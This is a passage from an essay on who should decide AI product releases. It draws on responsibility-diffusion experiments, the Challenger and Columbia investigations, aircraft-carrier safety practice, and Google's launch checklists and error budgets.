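The participants' own estimates fit this account. Those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were considerably more likely to take the money (correlation −0.54). But about 18% of those who were certain they could not save the mice still refused it. Most participants also overestimated their influence. About half put their chance of being pivotal above 10%, but given how often people actually refused the money, it was roughly 0.2%. More accurate beliefs would probably have led to more killing.

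Even if people had behaved in groups as they did alone, at least one of the eight would have taken the money in about 99% of groups, so the loss of every mouse is weak evidence that groups changed behaviour. The stronger evidence is that the share of people who took the money rose from 46.0% among those deciding alone to 58.6% in groups. Falk and colleagues think this understates the effect, because group members had eight lives at stake and people deciding alone had only one. They estimate from a model that only 8.9% of people would kill eight mice for €10 if they decided alone, though that estimate depends on assumptions about how moral reluctance to kill mice varies between people.

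The difference in the mouse experiment was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), so the replication matters. In the replication, participants could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3% of 120 people did (*p* = 0.004). In an unannounced second round, the selfish share barely changed among people deciding alone, but it rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members had just learned that the donation was gone.

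Falk and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that a participant may resent going without €10 while the others collect theirs. This has more to do with fairness within the group than with pivotality. The same resentment seems likely in a company where one team holds back a feature and another gets the bonus for shipping it.

Falk and colleagues call the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway the "replacement logic". They quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, who said that if he had refused to go along, "they would have just found another CFO", though he added that this didn't excuse him. An AI developer can reason the same way about its rivals, in which case even a chief executive with sole authority over a release may not feel that their decision determines the outcome.

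### Committees and chains

Falk and colleagues recommend giving individuals clear responsibility, which is an argument against letting five teams each release on their own, and equally against deciding by committee. Suppose a safety committee of seven decides by majority, and one member expects each of the other six to have an independent 80% chance of approving a launch. Her vote changes the outcome only if the others split three to three, which happens about 8% of the time. By the rule above, she would approve the launch to avoid a quarrel even if she thought the harm twelve times as bad as the quarrel.

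Giving each reviewer a veto makes her vote more likely to matter. If all seven must approve, her vote decides the outcome whenever the other six say yes, which happens 26% of the time. But she can still let a doubtful launch through and excuse herself by trusting a colleague to stop it, whereas the students in Bonn excused themselves by expecting the others to act badly.

In another version of the charity experiment, 240 participants decided one after another, knowing what those before them had done. Overall, 72.1% kept the money, including 145 of the 153 people who decided after someone had already destroyed the donation. Only 43.3% of those who went first kept it, close to the rate for people deciding alone, perhaps because the first person to destroy the donation stood out. In the second round, after nearly all the groups had lost their donation, 76.7% of those who went first kept the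 money. A safety reviewer at the start of a long chain may likewise be conscientious until she has seen people further along undo her work a few times.

In the experiment, nobody later in a chain could repair the damage, whereas at most release gates an executive can still stop a launch that a team has approved. The experiment is closer to a case where one team has weakened a filter that several products share, so the other teams' restraint no longer protects anybody.

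Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2010) compared decision structures in *Organizational Structure, Communication and Group Ethics*. Their groups made choices that could harm an outsider who had no say. Groups with a boss and a subordinate, and groups that had to reach consensus, both treated the outsider worse than groups that averaged their members' proposals. The groups with a boss treated the outsider better when the subordinate could speak to the boss before the decision. Averaging makes every member pivotal because each proposal changes the result. A company can't average yes-or-no launch decisions, but it could average its reviewers' numerical risk estimates and release only if the result is below a fixed limit.

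### Handing the decision to somebody else

People can also escape responsibility by delegating the whole decision. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. An employer in this position can get selfish decisions without asking for them, by continuing to hire agents who make them.

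Delegation doesn't always have this effect. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to divide the money themselves or leave it to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. An executive who insists on making every release decision may be unusually conscientious, or may just want to make sure that releases are approved.

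Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured who gets the blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points. A fair division gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one gave 9 each to players A and B and 1 each to two others. A could choose a division or pass the choice to B, who could not refuse it. One of the two others could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the rest of the group. The 144 students in the main version imposed these average punishments:

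| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chose the unfair division | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated, and B chose the unfair division | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated, and B chose the fair division | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| A chose the fair division | 0.19 | 0.15 |

A players who delegated avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair result and still collected 9 points whenever B was unfair. They seem to have anticipated this, since only 17% of A players delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, and the punishers continued to spare A.

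In this experiment, when punishment was possible, letting A delegate changed who was punished for the unfair division but had little effect on how often it occurred. The rate was 39% of groups when A could delegate and 38% when A could not.

A holds the decision first, but the design does not make A senior to B, and both gain equally from an unfair division. The experiment therefore applies about equally well to a team leader who sends a doubtful launch up to a vice-president and to a vice-president who sends one down, except that a real vice-president, unlike B, can send the decision back.

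Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring responsibility as each person's share of the increase in the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose outsiders think a company has a 10% chance of releasing an unsafe product. An executive hands the decision to a team that outsiders think has a 30% chance of releasing it, and the team does. The executive has raised the probability by 20 points and the team by 70, so their shares are 22% and 78%. If outsiders think the team is more cautious than the executive, the executive's share is zero. This measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of bad intentions and 21% for the outcome alone. The measure describes how people assign blame, and that blame can be unjust because it leaves out an executive who set the deadline months earlier.

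People can blame someone who had no real choice. In an experiment by Oexl and Grossman (2013), the first player delegated a decision to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. People still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player had picked one of those outcomes directly.

But an obvious attempt to shift blame can backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. Spokespeople were more likely than decision makers to express regret instead of presenting the decision as necessary, and recipients seem to have taken this as an attempt to shift blame.

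Teams may also fail to act on senior leaders' good intentions. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), the people in charge set ethically constrained targets for agents whose choices affected a third party. On average, the agents took from the third party instead of giving. The contract terms still influenced the agents' choices, even though nobody could enforce them, so a written safety target may have some effect even without a penalty.

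### Having to justify a decision

If sharing a decision weakens responsibility, an obvious remedy is to hold people accountable for their decisions. The effect depends on the kind of accountability. Under outcome accountability, others judge a manager by what happened after the launch. Under process accountability, they judge how she reached the decision, including which tests she asked for and how she responded to bad results.

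People readily judge decisions by their outcomes, even when the outcomes depend on luck. In another version of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, A could leave the choice to a die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair division. A lost an average of 2.98 points when the die picked the unfair division and 0.56 when it picked the fair one, although A's decision was the same. If a careless launch has a one-in-ten chance of doing harm, about nine in ten managers who launch carelessly will be judged on a good outcome.

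In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on when having to justify oneself improves judgment, and found that it often doesn't. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence. Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, wants accuracy, cares about the process more than the result and has not revealed its views.

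A typical launch review fails several of these conditions. The team has usually made its recommendation by the time it meets the reviewers, and a vice-president who has announced a date has made her views clear. Tom would probably write a better page about the pharmacy chatbot if he knew before testing began that a reviewer with no stake in the date would read Ines's transcripts and ask how he had weighed them. Process accountability is weaker, though, if the reviewers only check that each step took place, because Tom can then satisfy them just by completing the steps.

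### From students to engineers

All this evidence comes from people unlike AI engineers. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main experiment, a point was worth about $2.40, so the heaviest punishment cost a student roughly $17. An engineer blamed for a harmful launch could lose her job. That risk should make her more tempted to pass the decision on, but also more careful with any decision that others can trace to her.

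Anonymity probably made people in the laboratory experiments behave worse than they would in a company. The participants in Bonn could not talk to each other and collected their pay in sealed envelopes, whereas colleagues can discuss a launch and usually know who approved it. Testers are also paid to look for problems, whereas none of the students who heard the seizure had the job of responding to it.

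Uncertainty has the opposite effect. Falk and colleagues told their participants exactly what would happen to the mice, whereas an engineer who sees four strange answers in 200 doesn't know whether anyone will be harmed. That makes it easier for her to suppose that a colleague has already checked. Expertise might help her see the danger, but it could also make her more willing to rely on other experts. Darley and Latané told five of their students that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five still reported the seizure in time, which is mildly reassuring, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

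The street videos are the only evidence here from outside the laboratory, and strangers breaking up a fight are in a very different situation from a company deciding on a release. The experiments make it plausible that shared approval weakens responsibility inside a company, but they don't measure how much. A developer could find out by randomly assigning each of its minor updates to either one named approver or a group that shares the job, then counting the faults that each lets through.

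## The space shuttle and the aircraft carrier

Accident investigations show how professionals handle responsibility when careers, budgets and other people's lives are at stake. NASA, the US space agency, lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and all seven people aboard each died. Engineers had raised the relevant danger before each shuttle was lost. In the 1980s, a group of researchers began studying US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews do dangerous work every day with few accidents and junior sailors can stop the work.

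### The night before Challenger

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. Marshall's project managers were at what NASA called Level III. Above them were Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme (Level II), and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator at headquarters (Level I). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed from testimony how a warning from Thiokol's engineers failed to reach Aldrich or Moore.

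On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Cold stiffens rubber, and a stiff ring takes longer to move into the gap it has to seal. At 5:45 pm Eastern time, the engineers told Marshall by telephone that they thought the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood this as advice to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, understood it as a set of questions to look into and didn't tell Aldrich.

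A second conference began at 8:45 pm. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that the coldest launch so far, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), had let more soot past the main ring than any other. Somebody replied that a launch at 75°F had let soot through too. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, later said he had objected because Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

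Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the call and took thirty. Boisjoly kept arguing against the launch using photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson did so using a sketch of the joint. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers. At about 11 pm, Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

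Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that they would fail. Nobody had data on a launch near freezing, so nobody could prove that it was safe or dangerous, and whoever decided which side had to supply the proof largely decided the outcome.

The engineers could have made a stronger case from data they already had. The managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights had occurred at both low and high temperatures. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. NASA had begun leak-testing the joints at a higher pressure,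 which could itself lead to damage, but the chance is still about 1 in 90 among the 15 flights since that change. The cut-off between cold and warm was chosen in hindsight, so these figures somewhat overstate the evidence available that night. Even so, a chart of all the flights would have helped more than extra meetings or more senior reviewers.

The witnesses disagreed about how much pressure Marshall applied. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this, and Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

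At about 11:30 pm, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-ring concern a Level III issue that had been resolved. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all said afterwards that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. NASA launched Challenger at 11:38 the next morning, with the joints at about 31°F. Hot gas burned through one of the joints, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff.

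This case doesn't easily support either side of the dispute over whether to decide locally or escalate. The engineers closest to the boosters wanted to wait. The launch director testified that he would have waited too, although he said so knowing how the flight had ended. Managers ranked between the engineers and the launch director overruled the engineers, then decided that their superiors didn't need to know. They couldn't have withheld the objection if a rule had automatically sent any contractor's objection to the launch director.

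Taking the warning to the top would not have guaranteed a better decision, as a separate concern about ice that morning shows. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich directly that it could not assure him it was safe to fly. The president of Rockwell's space transportation division thought the company had advised against launching, but Aldrich understood only that the ice added a small risk, and he heard no request to stop. The Presidential Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and the decision to launch questionable, though the ice did not cause the accident.

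### How damage became normal

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The Presidential Commission traced how, over nine years, they came to accept it.

| Date of test, ruling or flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened instead of closing | Marshall's engineers asked for a redesign, but Thiokol expected no serious problem |
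| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982–83 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint opened | NASA stopped classing the joint as having a backup, then waived the requirement for one |
| February 1984 | Two more main rings were eroded | Thiokol calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 missing, so flights continued |
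| January 1985 | At 53°F, soot passed the main rings and heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, a main ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was eroded too | Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The limit accepted in 1984 left a margin of about 5%. A year later, the damage in the nozzle joint was nearly twice the predicted maximum. Thiokol and Marshall blamed a leak test that had failed to detect a bad seal. They raised the test pressure, although they knew that higher pressure blew more holes in the protective putty and that hot gas reached the rings through those holes.

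In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) looks back on the research into this record that led her to the idea of normalisation of deviance. She found the same sequence in launch after launch. Engineers found unexpected damage and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next flight came back safely, and that decision became the precedent for accepting slightly more damage.

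Safe returns were weaker evidence of the shuttle's safety than they seemed. If each launch had a 1-in-25 chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees because she thinks the people involved believed their analysis and were following NASA's rules. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found them on charts for other shuttle parts too, because NASA required engineers to judge the remaining risks before each launch. A waiver was a signed record that an extra review had taken place. More than 700 parts had the same criticality rating as the booster joint, so the rating alone alarmed nobody. The engineers who opposed the launch had agreed until the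 night before that the boosters were an acceptable risk, and they had drawn up many of the charts that supported this judgment.

Vaughan attributes the pattern to three conditions acting together. Each accepted risk made the next one easier to accept. Tight budgets and a crowded schedule made compromise on safety, cost and time seem like ordinary engineering. And the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though many people knew about the damage. Reviews at the lowest level involved thick packets of charts and day-long arguments, but by the highest level these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing that listed low temperature as a concern became a single page that didn't mention it.

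Vaughan's account doesn't settle whether everyone followed the rules. The Presidential Commission found that NASA's procedures required launch constraints to be reported to Level II, but officials there apparently never learned of this one. Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's draft, saying "You make us sound like puppets." He had warned Thiokol's management in writing six months before the accident, and he argued against the launch until the managers stopped listening. The culture Vaughan describes therefore did not control everyone equally.

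If Vaughan is even partly right, replacing reckless managers with conscientious ones will not prevent this kind of drift, and neither will adding more levels of review if each relies on a shorter version of the same analysis. The shuttle had four levels of review, and they repeatedly approved the O-rings. It might have helped if someone at each review had held to the original standard, that no hot gas should touch the rings, and asked why it no longer applied.

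### Columbia and the missing pictures

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released* summarised the official finding that hot gas entered through the hole the foam had made as the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, with 13 members and about 120 investigators, spent nearly seven months on the case.

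The foam's history resembles that of the O-rings. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit it, but foam had come off on most flights. It usually left small marks that technicians repaired before the next launch, so managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster, and managers cleared the next flight without fixing the cause.

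This time, the engineers raised their concern after the launch, and they were asking for information. A group that reviewed launch film saw the strike on the second day, but no camera had captured the damage clearly. The group's chairman asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military telescopes or satellites might have been able to take. Spaceflight Now's copy of the board's report lists three separate requests, including this one, and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

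One manager began arranging pictures with the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures, found no one who did, and stopped the effort. The engineers assessing the damage had wanted the pictures but had not requested them through the channel she checked. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but didn't send it because he didn't want to bypass his managers.

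The engineers needed pictures to show that the damage was serious, but managers saw no need for pictures without proof of serious damage. The burden of proof was reversed, as it had been in the Challenger teleconference, but this is harder to defend here because the engineers were asking only for pictures. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been feasible, though risky, if NASA had discovered the damage early. Taking the pictures would have been a small burden compared with the chance of a rescue.

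An AI developer faces a similar choice when a tester asks for another week of testing. A manager who wants evidence of a serious fault before allowing the tests that could find one may never get it. When the burden of testing is small compared with the possible harm, it makes sense to let the tester go ahead without first proving that the test is needed.

### An authority outside the programme

The shuttle programme was responsible for launching on schedule and within budget, and it could also waive its own technical requirements. In the clearest example, Mulloy, the manager who had to get the boosters ready, imposed a launch constraint and then waived it six times in a row. Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, as saying the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

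The board therefore called for an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications, requirements and any waivers to them, according to Spaceflight Now's copy of the report. It also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over every level of safety oversight. Seniority alone would not have been enough, since an executive who answers for the schedule has the same conflict of interest as Mulloy.

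NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to run its own tests and analyses. NASA then gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists for particular systems. It later reorganised so that this authority ran through engineering managers at each center rather than through the programmes.

An early public test came in June 2006, at the review before Discovery's second flight since the Columbia accident. The chief engineer and the head of safety recorded a "no-go" because foam could still break away from one part of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

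Unlike in 1986, the person with final authority received the objection in plain words and had to overrule it openly. But the technical authority did not control whether the shuttle flew with a known hazard. The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, just as 24 safe flights didn't show that the O-rings were sound. One launch is also weak evidence about the routine waivers that the board most wanted to take away from the programme.

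Independence would not necessarily have stopped NASA from gradually accepting O-ring erosion either. Vaughan notes that outside safety regulators visited infrequently and learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious. A technical authority that relied on Thiokol's charts would probably have accepted the same erosion limits. To judge differently, it would have needed its own engineers, access to the recovered rings and money for cold-weather tests. An AI developer's review board would have the same problem if it could refuse a waiver but had to take the product team's evaluation on trust.

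### Who can stop a flight deck

In 1984, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. They called these high-reliability organisations. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described flight operations on aircraft carriers as the most extreme of the activities they had studied. Crews launch and land jets within a short distance of fuel, weapons and each other, on a deck that moves with the sea.

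Rochlin and colleagues explain that no one on an aircraft carrier can know every task needed to launch and land aircraft safely, so the crew divides the work among small groups. This is Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge, in an organisation that can't use prices to solve it. On paper, the Navy's answer is a steep hierarchy with far greater powers of enforcement than any company has. Rochlin and colleagues expected a constant stream of formal orders and were surprised by how flexible the daily work was.

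Even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier's deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may review the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly praise one for being right. When the pace is high, officers also defer on other decisions to lower-ranking specialists who know the equipment or can see the problem. The formal ranks matter again once the pace drops.

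This works partly because a mistaken stop causes little delay. Suppose 100 people on a deck can each halt a launch, and each does so wrongly once in 1,000 launches. Together they will mistakenly stop about 9.5% of launches. If each stop lasts five minutes, the average delay is about half a minute per launch. If each stop lasted a week, the average would be about 16 hours, and managers would soon look for ways to discourage people from stopping launches.

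The sailor also has only a veto. A sailor who sees a loose bolt can halt a launch but can't order an aircraft into the air. The example therefore doesn't support letting each of five product teams release an unsafe feature on its own.

The carrier's safety record is harder to interpret. Flight Safety Australia gives Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Aircraft, decks and landing aids also changed in that time, so the fall doesn't show how much flexible authority helped. The Berkeley group also chose organisations because they had few accidents. Without comparable carriers that had many, nobody can tell which of the practices the group saw prevented accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research covered parts of organisations that did not necessarily represent the whole, since a carrier also has to navigate, store supplies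 and feed thousands of people.

### Central and local control at once

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems need local and central control at the same time, and that no organisation can provide both. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody predicted, so the operators on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, so everyone must respond at once in a planned and coordinated way, which requires central control. Some systems, such as nuclear power stations, are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that serious accidents in them were bound to happen eventually.

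La Porte and Consolini replied in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that an organisation can use different patterns of authority at different times. In routine periods, people follow rank and written procedure. When the work speeds up, they defer to whoever has the relevant skill. In an emergency, they switch to roles they have rehearsed. Central control comes mostly from training and shared procedures, so people still act in compatible ways when they act on their own.

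This reply is convincing for a carrier, where everyone can see the pace change, but less so for the evening of 27 January 1986. Thiokol's engineers thought they were facing an emergency, while Mulloy thought he was handling one of many problems that his level normally resolved without telling Aldrich. If authority shifts with the situation, people have to agree on what the situation is. That agreement matters less when one person can declare an emergency alone, as the sailor can.

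The reply also leaves open what happens when a problem is visible only across teams. Two teams can each make a sensible decision and still create a danger together, for instance if one loosens a chatbot's refusals while the other gives the same model access to customers' accounts. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argued that research on high-reliability organisations oversimplifies the problems of complex engineering, and that Perrow was too pessimistic about solving them. They preferred to design safety controls for the system as a whole, which is a central task even if people throughout the organisation then operate those controls.

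### Stopping a software release

A carrier's crew repeats much the same launch and landing cycle many times a day, and drills when it isn't flying. An AI developer also does some things often, such as releasing small updates to a chatbot, and its staff could practise withdrawing an update until they can do it within minutes. A new model with unfamiliar abilities is closer to a first flight. Junior engineers have no set of similar cases from which to learn when to stop it, so specialists and a slower review can contribute more.

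Failures on the carrier deck are hard to miss. If a cable snaps, everyone nearby knows within a second. Damage to the shuttle's O-rings stayed hidden until crews recovered and dismantled the boosters, and until then the launch looked like a success. Many failures of AI products are hidden in the same way. A software crash shows up on a dashboard, but when a pharmacy chatbot tells someone to take a double dose, the person may fall ill at home without connecting the illness to the advice. Letting teams decide locally is safer for faults they will see quickly and can reverse. For other faults, a developer first has to look for the damage deliberately, as NASA's engineers did when they took the boosters apart, and then give somebody outside the team the power to act on it.

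The deck crew members also broadly agree on the goal, and they are in danger if a landing goes wrong. At NASA, the people most exposed to the risk didn't know about it. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", according to the Presidential Commission. An AI developer's customers are in a similar position to the astronauts. Its staff may disagree about how much delay a small risk justifies, and they may lose a bonus if a launch slips. A company could give staff the sailor's right to stop work with a single line of policy, but few are likely to use it unless the company also protects their pay and careers when they turn out to be wrong.

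## Launch reviews in software companies and at Meta

Large software companies repeat the same risky step many times a week, so they have plenty of practice deciding who may stop it. Google counts any new code that makes a visible change for outside users as a launch, and it sometimes has up to 70 launches a week. It has published its methods in handbooks on site reliability engineering, its name for the work of keeping services running.

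### Checklists, coordinators and staged rollouts

In 2004 Google set up a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers, who audit launches and sign off on those they judge safe. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* explains that these engineers belong to the reliability organisation, which gives them an incentive to put reliability first. They are a modest version of the independent technical authority that the Columbia board wanted for NASA, except that they are also expected to speed launches up.

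A coordinator takes the product team through a checklist in which each question leads to a task. If the service stores data, the team must set up backups. If users could abuse the service, the team must limit each user's usage. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, also covers what happens when a machine fails and how the launch will affect other services. Such lists tend to grow, and at one point adding a question required a vice-president's approval. Under a later rule, whoever proposes a question has to justify it, ideally by citing an earlier launch disaster. This keeps the list short but makes it weakest on harms that haven't happened yet.

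One coordinator took 350 launches through the checklist in three and a half years, or about two a week. To keep up, the team gave low-risk launches an almost trivial checklist. A new feature qualified if, for example, it needed no new server program and would raise traffic by less than 10%. By 2008, 30% of reviews were for low-risk launches. Even so, Google acknowledges that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service "had become a legend", and that engineers tend to sidestep a process they find too burdensome. A very strict review process can therefore end up covering fewer launches. According to *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017), Google later turned the checklist into a self-service tool that the coordinators maintained.

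Almost every update then goes out in stages. Engineers install it on a few machines in one data centre, watch it for a set period, then extend it to the whole data centre and finally to the rest of the world. If the update fails its checks, the installation tools remove it automatically. Engineers can also put a new feature behind a switch, show it to 1–10% of users, and turn it off at once if something goes wrong.

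Releasing a change in stages makes the decision easier, because nobody has to judge in advance whether it is safe for everyone. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000 and the service has 100 million users. A full release would harm 100,000 people, while a first stage limited to 1% of users would harm 1,000, provided engineers noticed the fault during that stage and withdrew the change.

### The error budget

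Google's product developers and reliability engineers have reasons to disagree about how often to release software. The company judges developers largely on speed and reliability engineers on how reliable the service is, and each side knows things the other doesn't. Google's *Embracing Risk* says the two sides usually settle on an informal balance, but nobody can show that this balance reflects more than the engineers' negotiating skills. Google replaces this bargaining with a numerical limit called an error budget.

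Product managers first set a target for how reliably the service should work. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, the service may fail for 43.2 minutes (0.1% of 43,200). The monitoring system, rather than either side, keeps count. If a bad release takes the service down for 30 minutes, 13.2 minutes remain. Another 15-minute outage uses those up, and releases stop. Nobody has to prove that the next release is dangerous, whereas the night before Challenger flew, Thiokol's engineers were in effect asked to prove that the launch was.

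Google mostly counts failed requests instead of minutes, since some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with the same target that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. Once it exceeds that, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target. Senior leadership doesn't review each release, but the chief technology officer decides if the parties disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires.

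The error budget gives a product team a signal much like a price in Hayek's market. Google says that when the budget is nearly used up, developers themselves push for more testing because they don't want to lose their launch. Google adds that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches.

Google (2018) describes a freeze on new features as a last resort and suggests that teams first agree to spend more of their time on reliability. In one set of practice scenarios from Google, engineers block releases only after the 30-day error budget has run out and nobody has found the cause.

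The weak point is the target, which Google notes a team may choose to loosen if it is struggling to launch features. That can be sensible, because customers rarely notice the last fraction of a per cent. But moving from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the budget to 86.4 minutes, so releases can resume even though nobody has fixed anything. NASA loosened its erosion limits in much the same way. A budget is more likely to hold if the team that wants to launch can't change the target by itself.

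### Which AI harms fit a budget

An error budget counts all failures equally, which is reasonable for web pages that don't load, but Google makes an exception for some other failures. If a contacts app fails to show profile pictures, engineers can fix it while the service runs, but if it shows one person's private contacts to somebody else, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down.

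An AI developer could set budgets for slow replies, broken formatting and refusals of harmless requests. These failures are frequent and mild, and the user can usually try again. A budget for mistaken refusals would also help developers count the harm from excessive caution, which, as described earlier, they often overlook.

Serious harms are harder to treat this way. If the chatbot had 10,000 conversations a day, the pharmacy team's limit of 0.5% faulty answers would allow 50 a day. That may be fine if a faulty answer gives the wrong closing time, but not if it recommends a double dose. The company could set a separate budget of zero for dangerous answers, but releases would then stop only after somebody found the first one.

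A fluent, dangerous answer is hard to find because a server can log its own errors but counts that answer as a successful request. Conventional software has a version of this problem in outages where no component fails. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces these outages with the example of a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them.

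A chatbot's developer therefore needs people or another model to read a sample of conversations. Ines found four dangerous answers in 200. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so she could barely tell whether the team had broken its limit. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would miss it 99% of the time.

A budget doesn't work for a harm so severe that one instance is too many, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, because it would stop further releases only after the damage was done. For such harms, somebody has to decide before release, based on tests and argument, and it again matters who decides.

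### Surveys of software teams

Researchers have studied whether approval from outside a team prevents failures in ordinary software. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) drew on four years of surveys by DORA, a research group on software delivery, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Respondents reported how their teams approved changes, how often they released them, how long a change took to reach users, what share of changes caused a failure, and how quickly the team restored service after one.

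Teams that needed approval from a manager or a change board outside the team released less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered more slowly. They didn't report a lower share of failed changes. Forsgren and her co-authors concluded that this kind of approval was worse than having no approval process, and recommended review by colleagues on the team, backed by automated tests. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance.

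The 2019 *State of DevOps* report, based on nearly 1,000 new responses, found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no evidence that they had fewer failures. The link with low performance partly reflects DORA's definition of a low performer, which includes slow delivery. The finding on failures is more informative, since preventing them is the main reason to have a change board.

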